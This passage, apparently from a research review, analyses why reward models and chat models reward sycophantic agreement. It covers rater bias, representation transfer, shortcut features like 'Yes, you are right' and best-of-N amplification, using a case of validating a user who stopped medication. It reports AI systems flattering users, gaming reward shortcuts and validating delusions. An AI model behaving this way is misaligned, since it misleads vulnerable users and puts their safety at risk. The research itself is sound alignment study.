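A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs directly. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote a message in which a user states it and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, then compared a correction that explained the mistake with a reply that persuasively agreed with the user. The researchers made the agreeing replies as convincing as they could by picking the best of 4,096 attempts.

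The workers usually chose the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions the average worker chose the agreeing reply more than 35% of the time. A rate of 35% gives a reward gap of −0.62, so a reward model that fitted these labels would still score the correction higher, but by less than the facts justify. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and may have believed a persuasive falsehood. Checking facts would help with that error, but not with a rater who knows the user is wrong and still prefers the comforting reply.

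*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT study, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from existing preference data: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. Preferred replies scored significantly higher on emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest only ways of coping when the user needed to act. The later version covered four datasets, and the differences were again small.

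Of these measures, accepting the user's framing is closest to endorsement, while the validation measure largely follows warmth. The result suggests that raters like kind and tentative replies. It is weaker evidence that they don't care whether a reply accepts the user's premises, because they may rarely have had to choose between a reply that did and one that didn't. In the same study, language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies to another set of advice questions, compared with 60% for humans. If the replies in the preference data were similar, few pairs contained one reply that challenged the user and one that did not.

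The many ties in the survey by Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to the same shortage. For Community Alignment, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) generated deliberately varied candidate replies, because ordinary samples from a language model tend to be alike. About 70% of the pairs were still tied on agreeability. Raters cannot choose a correction that no model has written, which gives premise 2 a cause unrelated to their judgement.

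### Why raters might choose validation

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user. The reply may seem supportive, or the rater may share the user's belief. In the medication case, the first reason could apply to a stranger, who might find "That took courage" kinder than a correction. The second would matter mostly if the rater were the person who stopped the medication, since few strangers would believe that this person's family is plotting against them.

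Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when people label replies to their own prompts than when independent raters do, because the rater is then the user and always holds the user's belief. They did not test this.

The differences between the datasets fit the conjecture. On invalid moral claims, the margin was highest in Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own messages. It was lower in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers judged as if they had written the request, and lowest in Community Alignment. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so most of those labels must have come from someone other than the prompt's author.

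However, the datasets also differ in their instructions, the models that wrote the replies and the subjects users raised. Claims about the user's self-image appear in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and 10% of the Chatbot Arena examples. Language is a less likely explanation, because the Community Alignment margin was just +0.7% among its English examples. In a proper test, the author of a prompt and an independent rater would judge the same two replies.

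A third explanation concerns the conditions in which raters work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer replies that validate immediately and unconditionally, especially when the user is in distress. In their model, a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by δ. The average chance then rises from p₀ to

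p = p₀ + f·δ

Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, because it is always in the same direction. In one example, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating reply. An even split then becomes 53–47 in favor of that reply, and the reward gap rises by 0.12.

Strain of this size would matter less where most raters already favour correction. If 20% of raters would otherwise choose the validating reply in the medication case, the same shift raises that share to 23% and moves the gap from −1.39 to −1.21. Even if strain affected every rater, it would have to add 30 percentage points to bring the gap to zero. Strain could therefore strengthen an existing preference for validation, but it is unlikely to create a harmful one by itself.

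Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration and say there is still little direct evidence from people who compare replies. Most of what researchers know about strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material all day. One prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to such material. Testing this would require companies' records of what each rater saw and when.

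### The missing comparisons from acute danger

No public dataset appears to contain many human choices between validating and correcting replies to people in acute danger, such as those who are delusional, considering self-harm or stopping treatment. Ordinary data will contain few such cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. At the second rate, 50,000 conversations would include fewer than 50 such cases. Premise 2 is plausible for acute danger because these cases are rare.

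The same study contains the strongest evidence for the rival explanation in cases like the medication one. Claude emphatically validated elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or similar distortions and appeared to act on them. Most of those users still held these beliefs and showed no regret, so they had little reason to give a bad rating.

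If a developer trained on such ratings, the model could learn harmful validation directly. But a thumbs-up applies to one conversation and does not show that the user would have rejected a good correction. The people who leave ratings may also not be typical users. Because they were rating conversations about their own beliefs, the result is weak evidence of what an independent rater would choose.

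Clinicians have judged replies to people in danger, but one reply at a time. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and delusions. Even after a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists agreed poorly, with reliability ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated (1 is perfect agreement, and anything under 0.40 counts as poor). They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

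In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. One mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never ask for help again. The third emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI.

Raters can agree fairly well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judged how chatbots handled suicide risk, using categories from best practice to high potential for harm, with a reliability of about 0.77. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts made a simpler judgment, marking each of 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not harmful. Neither study had raters choose the better of two replies to the same message, which is the label needed to train a reward model.

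Comparisons might also produce more agreement than the ratings collected by Jafari and colleagues suggest. On a five-point scale, their most lenient psychiatrist scored replies about half a point higher on average than their strictest. A constant difference like that lowers the reliability figure but doesn't affect which of two replies each psychiatrist chooses. The psychiatrist who fears cold replies and the one who looks first for harm might disagree about how best to correct the person who stopped their medication, but both might still reject "Trust your own judgement."

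## How training in one context changes scores in another

The transfer hypothesis can hold only if comparisons from one prompt affect the scores for another. This could happen because, under Premises 3 and 4, the reward model uses the same representation of validation in safe and dangerous contexts, and training does not force it to learn that validation should score lower in the dangerous ones.

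### Why an ideal reward model would not transfer

The theorem by Shapira and colleagues rules out transfer in a reward model with unlimited data and unrestricted scores. Only choices between a reply y₁ that agrees with the user and a reply y₀ that corrects them can push the scores of the two groups apart, so the researchers summarise raters' preferences on a prompt x with a mixed-pair bias statistic:

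B(x) = average of ln[P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x)]

The average covers pairs of replies that the language model would write to x before reinforcement learning.

The theorem relates only the signs of the average gap and B(x), but its proof shows that the two quantities are equal. A model with no limits can match the raters' choice probability for every pair, so each difference in scores equals the log-odds of that choice, and averaging over the pairs gives B(x). The calculation doesn't use preferences on other prompts.

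Because the statistic averages log-odds, it can be negative even when raters choose the validating reply more than half the time. Suppose they compare one validating reply with ten corrections, one of which is exceptionally good. They choose the validating reply 60% of the time against each of the nine ordinary corrections and 1% of the time against the exceptional one. They therefore choose it 54% of the time overall, but B(x) is −0.09, which means the corrections score slightly higher on average.

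Small fitting errors change the gap only slightly. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, the gap differs from B(x) by at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For example, if raters in a dangerous context choose validation 20% of the time, B(x) is −1.39. With δ at 0.1, the gap is then certain to stay negative as long as the average error is below 12 percentage points.

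Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modelling, and they see this as a reason to use feedback that does not come from human raters. But their theorem assumes that reward modelling does not fail, so it cannot rule out such failures. They also found positive gaps in public reward models, but they had no rater preferences for the same prompts, so the gaps may reflect either the raters' preferences or poor generalisation by the models.

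### How one update changes other scores

A real reward model has the same parameters for every prompt. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, the reward head. The language model turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h(x, y), and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Write D(x) for the representation of the validating reply minus that of the correcting reply. The reward gap is then u · D(x).

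Suppose a rater prefers the validating reply in the harassment case, where the difference is D_s. The loss on this comparison is −ln σ(u · D_s), and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights to

u + η g D_s, where g = σ(−u · D_s)

Here g is the probability the model had given to the choice the rater did not make. In the medication case, where the difference is D_d, the gap changes by

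η g (D_s · D_d)

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the matching formula for the score of a single reply. If the inner product D_s · D_d is positive, rewarding validation in the harassment case also raises the gap in the medication case. If it is zero, the medication gap stays the same, and if it is negative, the gap falls. Premise 3 can therefore be defined precisely as the claim that a reward model shares its representation of validation between two contexts to the extent that this inner product is large and positive.

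The formula is exact only if training changes the reward head and leaves the representations unchanged. Razin and colleagues justify this simplification by citing competitive reward models built on fixed representations, and their predictions held in experiments that trained every parameter. However, fixing the representations can make a reward model much less accurate. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons. Their model predicted 63.8% of held-out choices with fixed representations and 72.1% when they trained the whole model. Training the whole model could make it better or worse at distinguishing safe contexts from dangerous ones, and the formula can't be used to predict which.

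Razin and colleagues trained reward models on prompts that asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred replies all expressed agreement, and the rejected replies all expressed disagreement. The reward models then preferred agreement on every new prompt, even after the researchers reworded the replies. Because the training data never rewarded disagreement, it resembles a preference dataset with no comparisons in which validation is dangerous. However, agreeing with these statements differs from endorsing a user's delusion, because the statements were not beliefs that a user had confided.

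Models trained with DPO ranked the original replies perfectly but, unlike ordinary reward models, got only about 2% of the reworded pairs right. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, so an update also depends on which words two replies have in common. Training on "you were right" could therefore make that phrase more likely in a dangerous context while making "that took courage" less likely. The weakness was specific to wording, since the DPO-style models did as well as ordinary reward models or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Evidence of transfer in a reward model therefore doesn't establish that the same transfer happens in DPO.

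### A feature for danger

A model with two features illustrates how the exception might be learned. Let the feature difference between the validating and correcting replies be (1, 0) in safe contexts and (1, k) in dangerous ones. The first feature represents validation in general, and k is how strongly the model represents the danger of validating in that context. If the reward head has weights (a, b), the score gap between the two replies is a in safe contexts and a + kb in dangerous ones.

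The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, k) is 1 for any k, so training on a safe comparison moves both gaps by the same amount. It changes a but not b. The gap in dangerous contexts is a + kb, so if a is 0.4, that gap is negative only if b is below −0.4 when k = 1, or below −4 when k = 0.1.

Comparisons in dangerous contexts change b, but they also lower a. When the correcting reply is preferred in one of these comparisons, the update subtracts ηg from a and kηg from b, and the gap in dangerous contexts falls by ηg(1 + k²). With k at 0.1, 99% of that fall comes from the change in a. The update therefore mostly lowers the score for validation in every context, and the next few comparisons in safe contexts reverse that change.

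The table applies this to the earlier mixture, in which the validating reply wins 60% of 900 safe comparisons and 20% of 100 dangerous ones. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.01.

| k | Value b must fall below if a = 0.4 | Share of a dangerous comparison's effect that comes through a | Comparisons before the dangerous gap turns negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | 99% | about 81,000 |
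| 0.5 | −0.8 | 80% | about 3,300 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% | about 700 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 20% | none: it is never positive |

With k at 0.1, training would take about 81 passes through the 1,000 comparisons. Developers often make only one pass through their data, as Bai, Jones and colleagues typically did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of chatbot training at Anthropic. A larger step size would shorten the training in every row. Many training algorithms also adjust the step for each weight separately, which would help the model learn from a weak feature.

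At the start of training, safe comparisons push the dangerous gap up at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the share of comparisons that are safe times the amount by which validation's win rate in them exceeds 50%. Dangerous comparisons push the gap down at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 × (1 + k²). The downward push is stronger if k is above about 1.4, so a model that represents danger this clearly never goes through a phase of favouring harmful validation.

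With long enough training, the reward head could learn to rank validation lower in dangerous contexts for any k above zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token replies and fixed representations, a reward head trained for long enough ranks replies as a maximum-margin separator would. That separator uses the smallest weights that give the preferred reply a lead of at least one point in every training comparison. If validation won every safe comparison and lost every dangerous one, those weights would be a = 1 and b = −2/k, and the gap would be +1 in safe contexts and −1 in dangerous ones. Without any dangerous comparisons, they would be a = 1 and b = 0, and the gap would be +1 in both. Premise 4 is therefore about training that is brief or has too few examples.

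### Agreement as a shortcut

Tien, He and colleagues studied causal confusion in reward models in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), before sycophancy in chatbots became a major concern. A reward model with causal confusion relies on something that merely accompanies the real reason for people's preferences. Irrelevant features, noisy choices and missing information about the situation could all make the problem worse. Agents trained on the mistaken rewards ended up in unfamiliar situations where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

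*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects this to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The same ambiguity arises when a reward model's training data includes validation only where it is deserved, because "reward validation" and "reward deserved validation" fit that data equally well.

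Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a shortcut of this kind. In each of 1,727 examples, a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and adds that they are not sure. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred reply 80% of the time and in front of the rejected reply 20% of the time. A reward model could predict about 80% of the choices from the phrase alone.

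They then trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, against the resulting reward model and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. For 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 replies contained the phrase. Two causal reward models, which add a penalty during training if replies with and without the phrase receive different distributions of scores, reduced this figure. It fell to 62.64% when the penalty compared all replies together, and to 19.78% when it compared preferred replies only with other preferred replies, and rejected with rejected.

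A plausible reason for the difference is that the phrase usually accompanies the better reply, so even a reward model unaffected by the phrase would give higher scores on average to replies containing it. A penalty on all replies together counts that legitimate gap against the model, while a penalty within each group does not.

These percentages overstate what the reward model did alone. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on the preferred replies, so it tended to produce the phrase by default. But the three reward models were trained on the same comparisons, and the large differences between the resulting policies are good evidence that the ordinary reward model had learned to reward the phrase.

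The user's suggestion is correct in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" is always true. A model that had learned to say this only to users who are right would have scored just as badly as one that says it to everyone, so these results are not evidence of transfer between contexts. To test for transfer, the researchers would have to keep the same training data and test the model on prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer.

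*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a similar experiment that measured the reward model directly. The researchers again added a prefix to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected replies, this time using "Sure, here is the response:" and the HH-RLHF data. They then added it at random to 30% of the test replies. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than a model trained and tested without the prefix, while their causal model lost 1.7 points.

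On four other datasets, the ordinary model lost 5.8 points on average. This is closer to transfer, because what the model learned from one set of prompts made it perform worse on others. The loss was 12.0 points on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, but only 0.2 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. However, the prefix signals willingness to answer and does not endorse the user's beliefs.

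The two works differ on the cause of the problem. Wang and colleagues draw a causal arrow from the irrelevant feature to the human label, so people's choices are biased. In the other work, the arrow runs from the feature to the predicted reward, so the model misuses what it has learned. The rater explanation and the transfer hypothesis disagree in essentially the same way.

Both works also aim for a reward that stays the same when the irrelevant feature changes. Validation needs a different remedy, because it is sometimes the right reply. In the two-number example, a good remedy would keep *a* positive and make *b* negative enough. Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty that is closer to this, because it applies only when the user's belief is false.

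### How strongly do models represent danger?

A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about psychosis, medication and abuse before it is trained on any comparisons. If it represents danger strongly as a result, k is large and a few comparisons involving dangerous situations could teach it the exception.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* offers some support for this view. The researchers gave language models arithmetic problems and simple factual questions along with a user's answer, then looked for one direction in the models' activations that marked agreement with correct answers and another that marked agreement with wrong ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Several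 other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The distinction also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers shifted its activations along the direction for agreement with wrong answers, it agreed with more wrong answers, while its agreement with correct ones barely changed.

In the two-number example, the cosine similarity between the safe and dangerous differences is 1/√(1 + k²). A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a k of about 0.14, and 0.07 to a k of about 14. A reward head that takes its input from the early layers would learn the exception very slowly, and one that takes it from layer 25 would learn it almost at once. But reward heads normally use the last layer, and the two directions partly converged again from layer 30 onwards.

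The conversion is only a rough guide. Each direction comes from comparing replies that show a behaviour with replies that do not, rather than comparing two replies to the same prompt. The models were also trained to write replies, not to score them. More importantly, the researchers kept only questions the model could answer correctly without the user's suggestion. A model that can calculate 18 − 12 can represent "5" as a mistake, but it lacks the information to tell whether a stranger's family is plotting against them.

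Bai and colleagues found that methods for detecting unusual inputs could reject most strange or harmful requests after seeing few or no harmful examples. This suggests that large models separate such requests from ordinary ones even without being trained to do so. But a request for help with a bank robbery is easy to recognise. The medication message is harder because, like the harassment message, it asks for reassurance about a difficult decision.

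Training on preferences may also weaken what the model already represents. Yang and colleagues argue that adding a new, randomly initialised reward head can distort a language model's features. Continuing to train the model on text generation during reward training raised its accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 73.4% to 79.8%, and from 70.3% to 78.7% with a tenth of the training data. They did not test danger separately, but a model could start with a large k and lose some of it as it learns to score replies.

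Bai and colleagues provide the closest precedent for transfer between contexts in a reward model. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies in ordinary conversations. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one, which became the rejected reply. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so training on helpfulness must have taught the models to tend to favor the more harmful reply when a request was harmful. The instructions to raters changed along with the context, so this is not a clean test of transfer between contexts.

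What a reward model learns from dangerous conversations could also affect its scores in safe ones. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained chatbots recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and they partly fixed it by training on more helpfulness prompts. If dangerous comparisons had lowered a, the reward model would encourage the same behaviour.

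Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to favour helpful replies to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both, and their results depended much less on the proportions of the mixture. This is the best evidence that a capable model can learn the exception. But about 44,000 of the 140,000 comparisons in the main dataset (31%) came from the conversations designed to provoke harm. If severe cases were as rare as in the Claude conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed, a dataset of the same size would contain fewer than 140 of them, which might be too few for a model to learn the exception.

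## How reward models score agreement with a mistaken user

Most tests of trained reward models use questions with known answers and a user who suggests a wrong one. These tests can show a positive reward gap, meaning that the model scores agreement with the user above a correction. They can't show what causes the gap, because researchers have mostly tested existing reward models instead of retraining them without the training comparisons in which agreement was right.

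### Wrong guesses and right ones

*One Bias After Another* tested five open reward models on four sets of questions, ranging from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level subjects. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested no answer. They then added a user's guess to the prompt and recorded how often the model favoured the answer that matched the guess.

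| Reward model | Favours a wrong guess | Favours a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A reward model that ignored guesses would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, since it had already ranked the correct answer first on every question.

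The second column helps to interpret the first. When the user guessed right, DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, stopped preferring the correct answer on 40% of questions, which a preference for agreement cannot explain. Its scores may be unstable. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, it picked correct solutions over incorrect ones no more often than chance, so it probably got many of the retained questions right by luck. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a much clearer case of rewarding agreement. It almost never stopped preferring the correct answer when the user guessed right, but it did on 58% of questions when the user guessed wrong.

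The three Skywork models had the same preference training but started from different language models, and their rates of wrongful agreement range from 24% to 43%. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B had different preference training, and their rates are 31% and 58%. Both the starting model and the preference training therefore seem to affect the rate, although each reward model was tested on its own filtered set of questions. The larger Qwen model's lower rate is consistent with the transfer hypothesis if larger models represent the exception more clearly. But the researchers did not vary how often agreement was right in the training comparisons, so their results cannot show whether safe comparisons caused any of the wrongful agreement.

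How often a reward model favours the wrong guess also depends on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured it on 12% of questions from PlausibleQA, a general question-answering set, and on 51% of the grade-school mathematics questions. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rates were 27% and 76%. Because the rates vary this much between two kinds of quiz question, the averages are a poor guide to how the models would score replies to messages about medication.

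### Removing the agreement direction

The researchers also tried to remove the tendency to reward agreement. They averaged the final-layer representations of replies that agreed with a user's guess, subtracted the average for replies that gave another answer, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then removed the part of each representation h that lies along p, leaving

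h − (p · h) p

If the reward head computes u · h, and D is again the difference between the two replies' representations, the gap changes from u · D to

u · D − (u · p)(p · D)

The change depends on p · D, which measures how much the two replies differ along the agreement direction. If that difference is the same whether the user is right or wrong, both gaps change by the same amount. In the two-number example, the gap is a in safe contexts and a + kb in dangerous ones, so removing the first feature leaves gaps of 0 and kb. If b is negative, the reward model would score the correction higher in the medication case, but it would no longer favour validating the person who reported harassment.

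The real results were similar but less consistent. Across the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, wrongful agreement fell significantly in 12 and rose in one. Helpful agreement was measured as how often a right guess led the reward model to the correct answer on questions it got wrong unaided. That rate fell significantly in 17 of the 20, including all 12 in which wrongful agreement had fallen. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it dropped from 70–96%, depending on the question set, to 20–37%.

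The same method worked well on a different fault. The reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure", which reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. Removing a direction for hedging nearly eliminated this penalty, with little loss of accuracy on a general test. Agreement seems harder to separate from the useful information in a reward model's scores.

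One reason may be that a reward model that lacks the information to answer a question cannot distinguish a user's right guess from a wrong one. Favouring the guess is then sensible if users are usually right, and removing the agreement direction removes that preference. The harassment and medication messages pose the same problem.

A reward model's score could still depend on the reasons a user gives. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence, such as an explanation of how a drug behaves in the body, from pressure, such as a claim that a doctor deserves agreement. They argue that a single reward score does not separate giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence, but in their experiments they trained language models with separate rewards for each and did not measure existing reward models.

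The failed removal is consistent with premise 3, that safe and dangerous contexts share a representation of validation, but it does not show which training data produced that representation. It could have come from raters who rewarded agreement with mistaken users, or from the text the language model was first trained on.

### Can a reward model tell the two kinds of agreement apart?

In a second test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the reward models' final-layer representations to tell agreement with a wrong guess from agreement with a right one. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five reward models. A similar classifier for reply length had an AUC of 0.996 on AllenAI-Llama-8B.

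Chat models seem to do much better. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports scores above 0.97 for the same distinction in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B. In terms of the two-number example, k may be large in the middle of a chat model and small where a reward head takes its input.

However, the two tests differ in other ways. The chat model's test used simple sums that it could answer correctly, while the reward models' test used harder questions. The classifier also needed one boundary that worked for all questions. A reward model could score the right answer above the wrong one on every question without such a boundary, because the scores for each prompt include their own arbitrary constant.

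A reward model might contain a usable distinction between sycophantic and factual agreement even if removing one direction fails to separate them. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* describes a chat model that represented the two in clearly different ways, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, mostly on matters of taste such as whether cats are better than dogs, but also cut agreement with correct statements of fact by 14%.

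### Average scores over many replies

Shapira and colleagues used longer and more varied replies. They took factual questions and added either a user's hesitant guess or an objection to the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 replies. They told it to support the user in 64 of them and to be accurate in the other 64. In one prompt, the user thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. One reply said "you're basically right", while another explained that muscle cannot become fat. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

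Agreement with a mistaken user scored higher on average than disagreement for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user objected to an earlier answer. The share was similar across all three reward models, even though the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the Skywork family, by contrast, the larger Qwen model favoured wrong guesses far less often than the smaller one. A larger model may therefore help only if its preference training is good enough.

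Style could account for part of the gap. The instructions for agreeing replies told the language model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those replies sound confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

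Whatever their cause, positive gaps are common enough to matter in later training.

### What optimisation does to a gap

Shapira and colleagues also worked out how a gap affects the policy. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. At the theoretical optimum, with β again the strength of the penalty for drifting, the share of agreeing replies changes by

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

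Here Z is the average of e^(r/β), and both this average and the covariance are over replies the policy would have written before this training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing replies have a higher average e^(r/β) than correcting ones.

Suppose the policy starts by agreeing with a mistaken user 10% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 points above every correcting one. With β at 1, the share of agreeing replies rises to 15%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 94%. If all replies scored the same, the share would stay at 10% however strong the optimisation. If the policy never agreed with the user to begin with, the share would stay at zero. Optimisation amplifies an existing difference in reward, whether that difference came from transfer or directly from raters.

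The gap in average score between agreeing and correcting replies does not always predict whether optimisation will increase agreement. Suppose the policy agrees half the time and every agreeing reply scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the rest are outstanding and score 5, so agreeing replies score 0.5 higher on average. Under very weak optimisation, with β at 10, agreement rises from 50% to 51%. With β at 1, it falls to 15% because exponential weighting strongly favours the outstanding corrections.

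Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection. It changes the share of agreeing replies by

N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of possible replies that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking of the replies matters. If 10% of replies agree with the user and these are also the 10% with the highest scores, the selected reply agrees unless every sample falls outside that group. With 16 samples, the share of agreeing selections is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%.

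To test whether the average gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Exceptional replies could in theory reverse the prediction, but they were evidently too rare to do so here.

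They also found that a version of this second language model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is harder to explain from the measured gaps, which were negative for most prompts. Sycophancy may have increased enough on the remaining prompts to outweigh the decreases, or the training may have used a reward with different gaps.

### Earlier tests on Claude 2's preference model

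Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For a set of 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and for two kinds of correction.

The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the correction did not explain the mistake. Corrections that did explain it usually outscored agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

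Both human choices and reward scores are available for these comparisons, which is rare. The average crowdworker favoured agreement in over 35% of them, and combining the votes of five workers gave better results. The preference model therefore seems to have favoured agreement on more of these misconceptions than a majority of raters would have.

Transfer would produce this difference, but the way the researchers chose the agreeing replies is a simpler explanation. They picked each one from 4,096 attempts using another preference model, which had been used to train a version of Claude only for helpfulness. Picking the best of that many attempts tends to find replies that preference models overrate, so it could have produced the difference by itself.

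In another experiment, the researchers preceded each conversation with a request for truthful replies, even where the user held false beliefs. The same preference model then selected less sycophantic replies from sets of up to 32. The model could evidently detect some falsehoods that its ordinary scores did not penalise enough. In the two-number example, this suggests that the weight b is too weak, not that a feature for danger is missing.

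Optimising against the ordinary preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made replies less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated mistakes about authorship more often, and its feedback on texts became more biased towards the user's opinion. It accepted wrong answers about as often as before. The covariance result offers one possible explanation, because a reward model's effect depends on which replies the policy already tends to write.

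*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also compared preference models with human judgments, and found that the models were skewed towards sycophancy and four other features, including length and vagueness, and were poorly calibrated to what people preferred. The paper links the skew to biases in the training data, and extra training on artificial comparisons reduced the miscalibration. A mismatch with human judgment is more informative than a positive gap alone, but it could still come from the original raters' choices, since those raters may have differed from the people who judged the test replies.

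### From quiz answers to dangerous decisions

Nearly all these tests use factual questions, whereas the transfer hypothesis is about endorsing beliefs and plans that put someone in danger. A reward model may do worse on the medication message than on a quiz question because it cannot check whether the family is plotting. It may instead do better, because the mention of stopping medication is a sign of danger that the quiz questions lack. Users in the quizzes also often say they are unsure, while someone with a delusion may be certain.

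No published test appears to compare reward models' scores for validating and correcting replies to people in a mental-health crisis or medical danger. Similar tests exist for chat models. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, grades their replies to delusional users from 0 for challenging the delusion to 2 for agreeing with or elaborating on it.

The closest evidence on reward models comes from *PRMB* (2026), which tests them on counselling dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The models were fairly good at recognising a therapist who judged the client or did not listen. They were worse with replies associated with a loss of motivation or hope, where even the best models often picked the right reply less than 65% of the time. Endorsing a delusion can sound like good listening and cause harm later, so reward models may also be poor at recognising it.

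Medical studies raise a similar concern about safety in general. In *ProMedical* (2026), existing open-weight models were less than 70% accurate at detecting critical safety faults in medical answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a paper on reward models, includes instructions for generating bad medical advice, some of which should reassure users that a symptom needs no attention or that treatment can wait. Such advice resembles an endorsement of stopping medication, but it can be bad whether or not the user already believes it, so a low score for it would not show that a reward model penalises harmful agreement.

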